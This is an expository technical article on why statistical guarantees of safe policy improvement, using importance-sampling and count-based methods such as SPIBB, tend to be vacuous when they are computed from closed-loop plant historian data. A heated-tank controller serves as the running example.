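# Why statistical guarantees of improvement over an existing plant controller fail on closed-loop historian data

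## Plant data, the incumbent controller and the promise of doing no worse

Safe policy improvement is a family of statistical methods for replacing a controller without trying out the replacement first. The methods compute a new controller from a log of the existing controller's decisions and their outcomes. They guarantee, with a stated confidence, that the new controller will perform no worse than the old one, to within a stated tolerance. They belong to offline reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that learns to make sequences of decisions from stored data alone.

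Statistical guarantees of improvement would be useful in industrial plants, where running an untested controller on live equipment can be expensive or dangerous. A refinery or a paper mill has years of minute-by-minute records to compute them from, but the existing controller was holding the process steady the whole time, and data of that kind usually make the guarantee vacuous.

### Control loops and historians

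A control loop consists of sensors, a controller and actuators such as valves and motors, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency. In a large stirred tank with a steam heater, for example, the sensor measures the temperature, which is the controlled variable. Operators enter a target temperature, the setpoint, and the controller compares it with the measurement to decide how far to open the steam valve. A disturbance is an unwanted change that tends to push the controlled variable away from the setpoint, such as a slug of cold feed entering the tank. The temperature drops, the sensor registers the drop, and the controller opens the valve.

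This is closed-loop operation, in which the output of the process affects its input. In open-loop operation, the valve follows fixed settings regardless of the temperature, like a boiler on a timer. NIST lists manual mode separately, for processes that humans control completely. For statistical purposes, though, an operator who watches the temperature and nudges the valve also closes the loop, only more slowly and less predictably. The incumbent controller, called the "baseline" or "behaviour policy" in the machine-learning literature, therefore means whatever produced the logged valve moves, including operators.

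Most loops run a PID controller, which adds a term proportional to the present error, a term that accumulates past errors (the integral) and a term that extrapolates the error forward (the derivative). Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and pulp and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers were PID. In the boiler-turbine units of one Chinese province, only 1.9% of controllers used anything more advanced than PID. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC, 2018) reported a survey in which 91% of respondents rated PID's current industrial impact high and none rated it low.

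The main advanced alternative is model predictive control. *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems* (2019), a review of automated medical devices, describes how the controller uses a process model at each step to find the best sequence of moves over a future time window, applies only the first move, and then repeats the calculation. In a plant, it rarely moves a valve itself. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016) says it typically sits above the PID loops and sends them setpoints. The same paper reports that half the PID loops in a typical plant show degraded performance after six months, which is a reason to want better controllers. Because the loops are nested, with cycle times that NIST puts at anything from milliseconds to minutes, anyone proposing a new controller has to specify which layer it replaces. A new PID controller would choose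 valve positions, while a new supervisory controller would choose setpoints.

The historian is the database that stores all this. *Data Historian*, a reference page from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists telemetry, events, alerts and alarms among its contents, which engineers and business analysts use. The volume of data is enormous, but it holds less information than its size suggests. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) points out that continuous plants are designed to run at steady state, and repeats an old description of the resulting records as "data-rich but information-poor".

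### A controller as a policy

The guarantees are stated in terms of reinforcement learning, which Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) explain for process engineers in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*. The state is the condition of the process at one moment, such as its temperature and concentration. The action is the control input, such as a coolant flow or a valve position. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, so every feedback controller is a policy. (A sequence of moves fixed in advance is open-loop control.) After each action, the process moves to a new state, partly at random because of disturbances, and incurs a cost, for example for setpoint error or energy use. Most of the literature on guarantees uses reward, which is the negative of cost.

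The return is the total reward over a stretch of operation. For the heated tank, the reward in each minute might be minus the squared temperature error, cut off at some limit, because the guarantees discussed here need bounded rewards. Some methods add up rewards over a fixed window of T steps. Others let the sum run forever but multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The performance of a policy π is then its expected return:

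ρ(π) = E[ r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + … ]

A common rule of thumb takes the horizon, the number of steps over which consequences count, to be 1/(1 − γ). With one-minute steps, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 minutes. If each reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax, the return must lie between −Vmax and Vmax, where Vmax = Rmax/(1 − γ). A guarantee is therefore informative only if it rules out some returns within that range.

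All of this assumes that the plant does not change over time. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) acknowledge in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that their guarantees are only approximate when the mechanisms producing states and rewards drift. Plants drift in this way as catalysts lose activity and heat exchangers foul.

### The improvement bound and how it can be empty

Write π_b for the incumbent and π_c for the candidate, the new controller. The improvement bound, in the form that Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, and most later work use, is

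Pr( ρ(π_c) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, often 0.05, and ζ is the accepted loss of performance, in the same units as the return. The word "improvement" somewhat overstates what the formula guarantees. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) note in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that ζ is slack, and that a candidate that satisfies the bound need not be any better than the incumbent.

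Thomas and colleagues use a slightly different formulation, in which the user picks a performance floor and a δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below the floor with probability at most δ. In their experiments, they set the floor at the incumbent's estimated performance, which is nearly equivalent to setting ζ = 0.

Both versions restrict one kind of mistake, approving a controller that is worse than the incumbent. Neither requires a method to approve a good controller, so a program that rejected every candidate without reading the data would satisfy the guarantee. A bound can therefore be true but vacuous, either because it rules out no possible level of performance or because it certifies only the incumbent.

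A guarantee is most plainly vacuous when its lower limit is at or below the worst possible return. Suppose returns can range from −100 to 0 and the incumbent earns −20. Any tolerance ζ of 80 or more then makes the bound vacuous. With ζ = 150, it guarantees only that the candidate will score above −170, although no return can be below −100. Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so on their scale a lower limit of zero or less is vacuous. In all their experiments, Laroche and colleagues found that an earlier bound, which Petrik and colleagues published in 2016, was trivial. That bound depends on the largest error in the estimated transition probabilities over all state-action pairs, and the error came out at 2, the maximum possible distance between two probability distributions on the measure used. A single pair that rarely appears in the log is enough to make the error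 that large.

Other algorithms compute the lower limit internally and return no controller if it is too low. Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the data to choose one candidate and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". On Mountain Car, a standard benchmark with a simulated car on a hill, the strictest version of the algorithm, which adds no convenient statistical assumptions, never changed the policy in 100 trials with 50 logged runs. Laroche and colleagues found that candidates from two rival methods also failed the safety test every time.

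Other algorithms always return a policy, but fall back on the incumbent where data are scarce. The method of Laroche and colleagues, known as SPIBB, sets a count threshold N∧. If a state-action pair occurs in the log fewer than N∧ times, the new policy copies the incumbent's probability of taking that action. If every pair falls short, the new policy is the old one, and the bound holds with ζ = 0 and complete certainty, but only trivially, because it compares the incumbent with itself. Falling back this way is reasonable for a cautious algorithm, provided the incumbent is safe, an assumption that Galesloot and colleagues single out as critical.

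An engineer can trade one of these outcomes for another without gaining anything. Galesloot and colleagues call the counts needed for a tight guarantee "prohibitively large", and Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, observe that practitioners set the threshold by hand instead of using the sample sizes from the theory. A lower threshold lets the candidate depart from the incumbent, but it also raises the ζ that the theory can support, and if ζ is large enough, the lower limit again excludes no possible return. The usefulness of a guarantee therefore depends on how far the certified controller differs from the incumbent and how ζ compares with the whole range of possible returns.

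### Loose bounds and impossible ones

A vacuous bound can have either of two causes, and they call for different remedies.

A bound is loose if more data of the same kind, from the same incumbent on the same plant, would eventually make it informative. The bound in the Mountain Car result was loose in this sense, because the strict algorithm could not guarantee an improvement from 50 runs but did so with 900. A better way of choosing the candidate reduced that number to 400. Sharper inequalities also help, because they make better use of the information already in the log.

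A bound is impossible if no amount of data logged under the incumbent would be enough to establish it. Suppose that two plants, A and B, would generate statistically identical logs under the incumbent, and that the candidate would beat the incumbent on plant A but fall short of it by more than ζ on plant B. Any procedure that uses only the log must approve the candidate equally often on both plants. Every approval on plant B is an error, so the procedure may approve the candidate at most a fraction δ of the time there, and therefore also on plant A, where approval would be right. This holds for any length of log and any choice of inequality. A Bayesian who starts with odds on A against B has the same problem, because statistically identical logs leave those odds unchanged.

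Suppose the incumbent has never opened the steam valve beyond 60%, and the candidate sometimes would. On plant A the extra steam heats the tank faster, and on plant B it lifts a relief valve. Ten more years of records with the valve below 60% would not distinguish the two plants. Engelen and colleagues note that the model SPIBB estimates from the log disables an action in any state where the log has no data on that action. The importance-sampling estimates of Thomas and colleagues come out too low when the candidate takes actions that the incumbent never takes. Both methods err on the side of caution, but neither can determine how the plant responds when the valve opens beyond 60%. Feedback can also make plants indistinguishable when the valve moves all the time, a problem that control engineers study as closed-loop identifiability.

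Whether a bound is impossible depends on which plants one is prepared to consider. If an engineer can rule out plant B on physical grounds, a bound becomes possible but loose, and the guarantee now depends on the physics being right. A loose bound can be as useless to a plant manager as no bound at all, for example if it needs ten thousand years of records. The distinction still matters because longer logs or better statistics may tighten a loose bound, while an impossible one requires new assumptions or new experiments. In the same spirit, Siang and colleagues recommend that process engineers building dynamic models discard long steady stretches with no excitation, because those stretches add nothing useful however many there are.

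### A heated tank

One small example will serve for all the calculations. Let y(t) be the temperature of the stirred tank in minute t, measured as a deviation from its setpoint, and u(t) the position of the steam valve, measured as a deviation from its usual opening. The tank obeys

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + e(t)

where e(t) is a random disturbance that averages zero and is independent from one minute to the next. A model with a single state variable is crude but respectable here. Åström and Murray consider one sufficient whenever a single variable captures the storage of mass, momentum or energy, and their examples include the level in a tank and the concentration in a well-mixed volume.

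The tank's open-loop time constant, the time it takes to complete about 63% of its response to a step change in the valve, is 240 minutes. With one sample a minute, a = exp(−1/240) = 0.99584. The other coefficient is b = 1 − a = 0.00416, so holding the valve one unit further open eventually raises the temperature by one degree.

The incumbent is a proportional controller, u(t) = −k·y(t) with k = 1: for each degree above the setpoint it closes the valve by one unit. A real loop would normally include integral action, because proportional control alone leaves a permanent error after a lasting disturbance. The example omits it to keep the incumbent down to one number. Substituting the controller into the tank equation gives the behaviour that the historian records:

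y(t+1) = (a − b·k)·y(t) + e(t) = 0.99168·y(t) + e(t)

In a year of operation, the historian records 525,600 samples of temperature and valve position. For methods that need separate runs of fixed length, the year divides into 1,095 eight-hour shifts of 480 samples each. The candidate controller has the same form as the incumbent but twice the gain, k = 2.

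## Importance-sampling bounds when the incumbent hardly varies its actions

Importance sampling can judge the gain-2 controller from shifts that the gain-1 controller ran. It gives more weight to shifts in which the incumbent happened to act as the candidate would have. It needs no model of the tank, but the incumbent must sometimes take different actions in the same state.

### Reweighting the log

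Let τ be one logged run (a trajectory, in the literature), with its T states, actions and rewards. For the tank a run is one eight-hour shift, so T = 480. R(τ) is the return of the run, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The probability of a run is a product of the probabilities that the controller takes each action and the probabilities that the plant responds as it did. The plant responds in the same way whichever controller is running, so its factors cancel when one divides the run's probability under the candidate by its probability under the incumbent:

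w(τ) = Pr(τ | π_c) / Pr(τ | π_b) = ∏ π_c(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)

This ratio is the importance weight. If the incumbent opens the valve a notch with probability 0.2 and the candidate would do so with probability 0.6, that move multiplies the weight by three. If both otherwise leave the valve where it is, not moving it multiplies the weight by 0.4/0.8, or one half.

The importance-weighted return is X = w(τ)·R(τ). Its average over runs of the incumbent is

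E_b[X] = Σ Pr(τ | π_b) · [Pr(τ | π_c) / Pr(τ | π_b)] · R(τ) = Σ Pr(τ | π_c) · R(τ) = ρ(π_c)

The weighted returns average out to exactly the candidate's performance, provided the incumbent has some chance of producing every run the candidate could produce.

### From weighted returns to a guarantee

An average over a finite log can be far from the true average, especially when a few runs have enormous weights. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, illustrated this with 100,000 runs of a simplified, 20-step Mountain Car task. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was about 10^9.4. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the true average from below by subtracting a margin proportional to the largest possible value from the observed average. Here it gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, although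 the true average lies between 0 and 1.

Their remedy is to cut off every weighted return at a level c, so that Y = min(X, c). Truncation can only reduce the average, so any lower limit on the average of Y is also a lower limit on ρ(π_c). Dividing by c puts the truncated values between 0 and 1, where an existing inequality by Maurer and Pontil applies. That inequality uses the variance observed in the sample instead of the unknown true variance. Multiplying by c again gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

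ρ(π_c) ≥ Ȳ − 7c·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − s·√(2·ln(2/δ) / n)

where n is the number of runs, Ȳ is the average of the truncated values and s is their standard deviation. A large c makes the second term large, while a small c discards much of the average. On the Mountain Car data the best c was around 100, and the limit came out at 0.154. Without truncation, the same inequality gave −129,703.

The bound holds only if c is chosen independently of the runs to which it applies, so the method sets aside a twentieth of the runs for choosing c. Keeping separate data for finding a candidate and for testing it has a similar purpose. If an engineer tests two candidates on the same data and accepts either one that passes, the chance of a wrong approval can reach 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected the original paper's treatment of repeated testing in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*.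 Over k rounds, the chance of at least one wrong approval can reach kδ. A plant that ran the test monthly with δ = 0.05 could guarantee only that this chance was at most 60% over a year.

With ideal data, the bound is tight enough to be useful. If the candidate is the incumbent itself, every weight equals 1. If returns also have a standard deviation of 0.2, then with c = 1, δ = 0.05 and the tank's 1,095 shifts, the second term is 0.008 and the third is 0.016, so the limit is about 0.024 below the average. This calculation treats the shifts as independent, which is optimistic for a slow process.

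Two variants narrow the margin by relying on assumptions that are false but often reasonable, so Thomas and colleagues call them "semi-safe". One uses Student's t-test, which assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. In the ideal tank example, it would cut the margin from 0.024 to 0.010. The other uses a bootstrap, which draws 2,000 new samples from the logged values, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages. Thomas and colleagues tested the strict bound and both variants on a skewed distribution resembling that of weighted returns. The strict bound never exceeded the true mean in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate approached the permitted 5% as samples accumulated, and the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout.

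They also tested complete policy improvement on a 4 × 4 gridworld, on Mountain Car and on a simulator of online advertising built from real company data. With the bootstrap, they could guarantee improvements from as few as 50 runs, and each variant accepted a worse policy in at most 0.6% of cases. However, these problems suit the method because the policies used softmax action selection, which gives every action some probability, and the gridworld runs lasted only 10 steps.

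Even so, the strict bound can require a lot of data. In the earlier advertising study, each run had 20 steps and the policy chose between two classes of advertisement. The new policy earned 0.086 clicks per run and the old one 0.0765. The strict bound required two million runs to certify an improvement, and the certified level was only 0.077 clicks per run. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day and could collect that many runs within weeks, whereas collecting them from the tank would take about 1,800 years.

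### An incumbent that never varies

A PID controller with fixed settings computes a single valve position from its inputs, and every other position has zero probability. Bloor and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers are deterministic in this way, so the importance weight is zero wherever the candidate proposes a different action.

In the tank, the incumbent sets u = −y and the candidate would set u = −2y, so the two agree only when the temperature is exactly at its setpoint. A shift's weight is a product over its minutes, and a single minute away from the setpoint makes it zero. All 1,095 weighted returns are therefore zero. With c = 1, the lower bound on the candidate's score is −0.008, which is uninformative because scores cannot fall below 0. The t-test and the bootstrap give a lower limit of exactly zero because a sample of zeros has no spread.

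A candidate that deviates less from the incumbent hardly does better. Suppose that each minute it copies the incumbent's valve position with probability 0.99 and otherwise chooses a different one. The incumbent took its logged action with probability 1, so every 480-minute shift gets a weight of 0.99^480, or about 0.008. The estimate is therefore less than 1% of the logged return, even before the bound subtracts a margin for uncertainty.

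All these limits remain valid even when the incumbent cannot produce some of the candidate's runs. The sum in E_b[X] omits those runs, and because rescaled returns are never negative, the omission can only lower the total, as Thomas and colleagues prove in an appendix to the advertising study. In effect, the estimate gives every run missing from the log the worst possible score, so an excellent candidate and a disastrous one get the same limit.

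More years of data would only add more zeros. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) describes weighting under a deterministic logging policy as "unidentified rather than merely noisy". Certifying the gain-2 controller by importance sampling is therefore impossible, in the previous section's sense, unless other knowledge connects the two controllers. Sensor noise does not help, because the valve position is still a fixed function of the logged reading even when a noisy thermometer makes the valve move.

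Operators and frequent retuning do add variation, but a historian usually records only the chosen valve position, not the probability of choosing it or any alternative. *HOFLON* (2025), which applies offline reinforcement learning to process start-ups and grade transitions, treats the policy behind such data as unknown.

An analyst can try to estimate the missing probabilities by fitting a distribution of valve positions to each state. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) requires the ratio of probabilities to be known or consistently estimated. In a plant, much of the fitted spread may come from operators acting on information that the historian lacks. If the analyst treats that spread as random jitter, the weights will be wrong and the bound may be false, which is worse than vacuous.

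Researchers in other fields have developed methods for deterministic logs, but each relies on another source of variation. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that all existing estimators fail drastically on such logs and instead uses the randomness of users' clicks, for which a steam valve has no equivalent. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses data from other domains. In a plant, these would be similar tanks with differently tuned controllers, and the method would work only to the extent that the tanks respond alike. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) compares cases just on either side of the boundary at which a deterministic rule switches between two actions. An on-off thermostat has such a boundary, but a proportional controller does not, because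 its output changes smoothly.

### An incumbent that varies a little

Now suppose that the incumbent adds Gaussian jitter with standard deviation σ to its valve position every minute, and that someone has recorded σ. The candidate adds the same jitter, but its average position differs by Δ. Let z be the incumbent's jitter in units of σ, so that z has a standard normal distribution. Dividing one normal density by the other gives the weight for a single minute:

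π_c(a | s) / π_b(a | s) = exp( z·Δ/σ − Δ²/(2σ²) )

The average of this ratio is 1, as it must be. The spread depends on the average of its square, the second moment. For a standard normal z, the average of exp(kz) is exp(k²/2), so with k = 2Δ/σ

E[ratio²] = exp(2Δ²/σ²) · exp(−Δ²/σ²) = exp(Δ²/σ²)

The jitter is independent from minute to minute, so the second moments multiply:

E[w²] = exp(TΔ²/σ²)

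Confidence bounds built on importance sampling generally depend on either the largest possible weight or the second moment of the weights, E[w²], according to *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026). If the incumbent's and candidate's actions follow normal distributions with equal variance but different means, the weights have no upper limit, so only the bounds based on the second moment can be used. As a rule of thumb, n weighted runs give about as much information as n/E[w²] runs of the candidate itself.

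The table applies the formula to a year of 480-minute shifts. The last column shows roughly how much of the candidate's true performance the truncated bound would certify with the best choice of c, if every shift earned the same return.

| Shift Δ | Second moment of the weight | What 1,095 shifts are worth | Median weight | Share of performance certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05σ | 3.3 | 330 | 0.55 | 81% |
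| 0.10σ | 122 | 9 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 0.15σ | 49,000 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 10% |
| 0.20σ | 2 × 10⁸ | 0.000005 | 0.00007 | under 1% |

At Δ = 0.1σ, a difference that would be hard to see on a trend chart, the candidate would have to score more than twice as high as the incumbent to pass the test. At Δ = 0.2σ, half of the average comes from shifts with weights above about 15,000, which the incumbent produces about once in 155 years.

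The result is worse for the tank's actual candidate. It differs from the incumbent by y(t), which is also the size of the incumbent's own corrective moves. For Δ to be typically 0.1σ, the jitter would have to be ten times as large as those corrections, so nearly all the valve's movement would be random. The formula also assumes a constant Δ, but the tank's temperature can stay well away from its setpoint for an hour or more, and the weights grow fastest during these periods. Squaring the weight has the same effect as doubling the candidate's difference from the incumbent, so the exact second moment is the average of exp(Σ y(t)²/σ²) with the tank running at a gain of 3. With jitter ten times the size of the corrections, that average becomes infinite well before the end of the shift.

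This exponential growth is general. If the one-step ratio never exceeds C, then Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show that the estimation error is at most of the order of

Vmax · √( C^T · ln(1/δ) / n )

The error stays manageable only if C is within about 1/T of 1, which restricts the method to candidates very close to the incumbent. In the Gaussian case, this means Δ can't be much larger than σ/√T, which is 0.046σ for an eight-hour shift (T = 480). The simplest example has one state and two actions, and the incumbent chooses between them by tossing a fair coin at each step. A moderate log is enough to learn each action's reward, but a run that matches a deterministic candidate has a weight of 2^T, or about 3 × 10^144 for the same shift.

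Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) note in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* that candidates similar to the incumbent are more likely to pass safety tests of this kind, regardless of merit, because their estimates have lower variance. They propose running several different controllers, each already certified as safe, and pooling the data. A plant that has only run one controller would first need certificates for the others.

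The problem may also not show up in the log. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates the variance exactly in an example where it grows by a factor of 1.43 per step, from 2.8 at 4 steps to 5.8 × 10⁹ at 64. An estimate from 100,000 simulated runs wrongly put the variance at 64 steps below the variance at 32, because the runs responsible for most of the variance were too rare to appear in the sample.

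In a gridworld example from Thomas's *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), one run had a probability of about 0.5 under the candidate and 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ under the incumbent. That run accounted for more than half of the estimator's expected value but never occurred in the simulated data. When large importance weights do occur, squaring them can produce numbers too large for the computer to represent, as often happened in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026).

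### Other ways of weighting

Several estimators reduce the variance, though they differ in how much of the problem they remove.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 and often makes its error much smaller. But with a single run, the weight cancels and the estimate is just the incumbent's return on that run. Nearly the same happens when one run has almost all the weight, so the estimate can look normal while containing almost no information about the candidate.

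Weighted importance sampling can also overestimate the candidate's value when the incumbent never takes some of the candidate's actions. Thomas gives an example with two outcomes, worth 0 and 1. The candidate would produce each half the time, so its true value is 0.5, but the incumbent always produces the outcome worth 1. The estimate is therefore 1, however much data there are. If all the weights are zero, as for the deterministic tank, the estimate is zero divided by zero and so undefined.

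Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that minute, because later actions cannot affect an earlier reward. With Δ = 0.1σ, the second moment is 1.8 after one hour. By the end of the shift it is again 122, so the method works best when early rewards matter most. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) tried it on simulated robots with runs of up to 1,000 steps. Although 90% of the logged actions came from the policy under evaluation, the estimates still tended either to vanish or to have extremely high variance.

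Doubly robust estimators predict the return with a learned model and use importance weights only to correct the prediction's errors, so the weights matter little when the prediction is good. If the incumbent never took the candidate's actions, though, the log has no data to correct the prediction for those actions, and the estimate depends on the learned model. Bloor and colleagues conclude that neither weighted nor doubly robust estimators solve the problem of deterministic controllers.

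Marginalised importance sampling handles the horizon much better. It compares how often each controller would visit each combination of state and action, instead of weighting whole runs. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) defines the weight as the candidate's visiting frequency for a state-action pair divided by that pair's frequency in the data. The 480 ratios drop out of the formula because the route the tank took to its present temperature no longer matters.

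The improvement is large in the tank. Temperatures under the gain-2 controller would have a standard deviation about 18% smaller than under the incumbent, so the log covers them well. If the incumbent's jitter were twice the size of its usual corrections, the second moment of the marginal weight would be only about 1.2. The exponential growth with T therefore comes from weighting whole runs, and a plant with enough jitter could avoid it.

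Marginalisation still requires every pair of temperature y and valve position u that the candidate would visit to have a positive probability in the data. Without jitter, the incumbent's pairs lie on the line u = −y and the candidate's on u = −2y. These lines cross only at the setpoint, so the data include none of the candidate's other pairs, even though they cover every temperature it would visit.

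The method also needs an estimate of the frequency ratio, so any guarantee has to account for the error in that estimate. It assumes that the recorded state contains everything that affects what the plant does next. This holds for the tank, which was defined with one state variable, but a real historian may not record the feed composition or the condition of a catalyst. Jiang and Xie point out that ordinary importance sampling still applies directly when part of the state is hidden, because it does not use the state.

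### Treating nearby actions as equal

Kernel smoothing removes the requirement that logged and proposed actions match exactly. It treats a logged action as partial evidence about a nearby proposed action, with a weight that falls as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth h determines how close the two must be for the logged action to carry much weight.

For a single decision with one continuous action, *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies* (2020) finds a bias proportional to h² and a variance proportional to 1/(nh), where h is the bandwidth and n is the number of samples. A wider bandwidth therefore uses more data but includes actions that the candidate would not take. The bandwidth that best balances bias and variance shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/5), so a thousand times more data would narrow it only by a factor of about four.

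Smoothing was designed for deterministic candidates, but it still needs an incumbent that varies its actions. *Policy Evaluation and Optimization with Continuous Treatments* (2018) assumes that the density of logged actions at the candidate's action stays above a positive constant. In the tank without jitter, that density is zero whenever the temperature is off its setpoint. Widening the bandwidth enough to span the gap between −y and −2y would make the method treat the two controllers as the same and report the incumbent's performance as the candidate's.

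The difficulty grows with the number of valves or setpoints. *Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies* (2024) shows that bias dominates the error when the number of action dimensions is much greater than four, even with the best bandwidth. A supervisory controller with twenty setpoints is well within that range. The estimator in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) improves on earlier ones for single decisions, but it performs significantly worse when rewards are continuous, as squared temperature errors are. Multiplying kernel weights over 480 minutes would also bring back the exponential growth.

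Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, are more open about the uncertainty caused by actions missing from the log. They assume a limit on how quickly the average outcome can change between similar cases, then calculate the lowest and highest values of the candidate that are consistent with that limit and the data. This gives a range instead of a single estimate, and the width of the range depends on the assumed limit. For the tank, this limit would have to come from physics, because the log has no data away from the line u = −y.

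### The price of passive data

A better estimator might still be waiting for someone to discover it. For the more ambitious goal of finding a nearly optimal controller, there is a proof that no estimator can avoid an exponential cost in general. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, considered problems with S states, A actions and runs of H steps, in which someone must fix the logging policy before knowing anything about the system. To come within ε of the best possible return with confidence 1 − δ, any algorithm needs a number of runs of the order of at least

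A^min(S−1, H) · ln(1/δ) / ε²

The proof uses a system that works like a combination lock, where only one sequence of actions leads to the reward. A logging policy that doesn't adapt to the data it has collected will rarely produce the whole sequence. With two actions, 21 states and a longer horizon, the exponential factor is 2^20, or about a million.

That figure is for the best logging policy, which chooses actions uniformly at random, and no plant operates like that. For other policies, each factor of A becomes 1 divided by the probability of the least likely action. If the incumbent takes the rarer of two actions 1% of the time in every state, the million becomes 10^40, and if it never takes that action, the requirement is infinite. Even when the logging policy is already within 2ε of the optimum, finding a policy within ε can take exponentially many runs.

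Xiao and colleagues also suggest that published results often look more encouraging because promising benchmark results almost always come from logs of a near-optimal policy with added noise, a kind of data collection they call unrealistic.

The theorem does not rule out safe improvement in a plant, because it concerns the worst system of a given size, and a heated tank responds to its valve much more smoothly than a combination lock. Near-optimality is also harder to achieve than improvement. An algorithm can satisfy an improvement bound by making one small, well-supported change to the incumbent, while a nearly optimal controller may depend on a sequence of actions that the log does not contain.

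## Count-based bounds when states and actions are continuous

Count-based methods build a model of the plant from the log and depart from the incumbent controller only where the log has enough examples. They avoid importance sampling's product of 480 ratios, so the amount of data they need grows much more slowly with the horizon. But they require finite sets of states and actions, and a plant's states and actions are continuous. Engelen and colleagues note that most methods with an improvement guarantee rely on discrete environments.

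An engineer therefore has to divide the temperature range into bins and the valve's travel into a few settings. A temperature bin s and a valve setting a make up a state-action pair. If N(s, a) is the number of logged minutes in that pair, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of those minutes after which the tank was in bin s′, the estimated transition probability is

P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

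### Planning for every plausible plant

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, put a limit on how wrong each estimate can be. For every pair, an error function e(s, a) limits the distance between the estimated and true probabilities, summed over all next states. All the models within the limits form a set Ξ of plausible plants, which contains the true plant with probability at least 1 − δ. The method then looks for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the incumbent:

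max over π of min over ξ in Ξ of [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_b, ξ) ]

The incumbent controller scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the true plant is in the set, that policy performs no worse on it than the incumbent.

The formula compares both controllers on the same plant. A more common test compares the candidate's worst case with the incumbent's best case, even if the two cases come from different plants. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the incumbent has a return of 10 on one plausible plant and −10 on another, while the candidate has returns of 11 and −9. The candidate is better by 1 on both plants, but it fails the common test because its worst return, −9, is below the incumbent's best, 10, and the incumbent would fail against itself for the same reason.

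Petrik and colleagues prove that their exact problem is NP-hard, so they propose an approximation that assumes no error in the transitions for the incumbent's own actions. This is reasonable for a deterministic incumbent with a long log. But Laroche and colleagues point out that if the incumbent takes every action some of the time, the approximation amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with no protection.

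### Copying the incumbent where data are scarce

SPIBB, the method of Laroche and colleagues, replaces the worst-case search with a simple rule about counts:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from the log, and count how often each pair occurs.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than N∧ occurrences as uncertain.
3. In each state, give every uncertain action exactly the probability that the incumbent gives it.
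4. Give all the remaining probability to whichever well-sampled action has the highest estimated return.
5. Recalculate the estimated returns under the new policy, and repeat from step 3 until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with four actions whose estimated returns are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The incumbent takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the log has too few examples of the first and last. SPIBB keeps those two at 0.1 and 0.2, even though the last has the highest estimated return, and gives the remaining 0.7 to the third action. A variant can reduce the probability of an uncertain action but not increase it, so its probabilities are 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.2. The variant did better in most of their experiments, but it has no improvement guarantee.

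The proof for the main version also assumes that the incumbent produced the log. If someone has retuned the loop every spring, each year's data come from a different controller.

### Where the threshold comes from

The count threshold that the theory requires is

N∧ = 32 · Vmax² / (ζ²·(1 − γ)²) · ln( 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ )

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, obtained this form by rearranging the 2019 bound. They left out one helpful term, the improvement that the model predicts, because its size is unknown until the algorithm has run.

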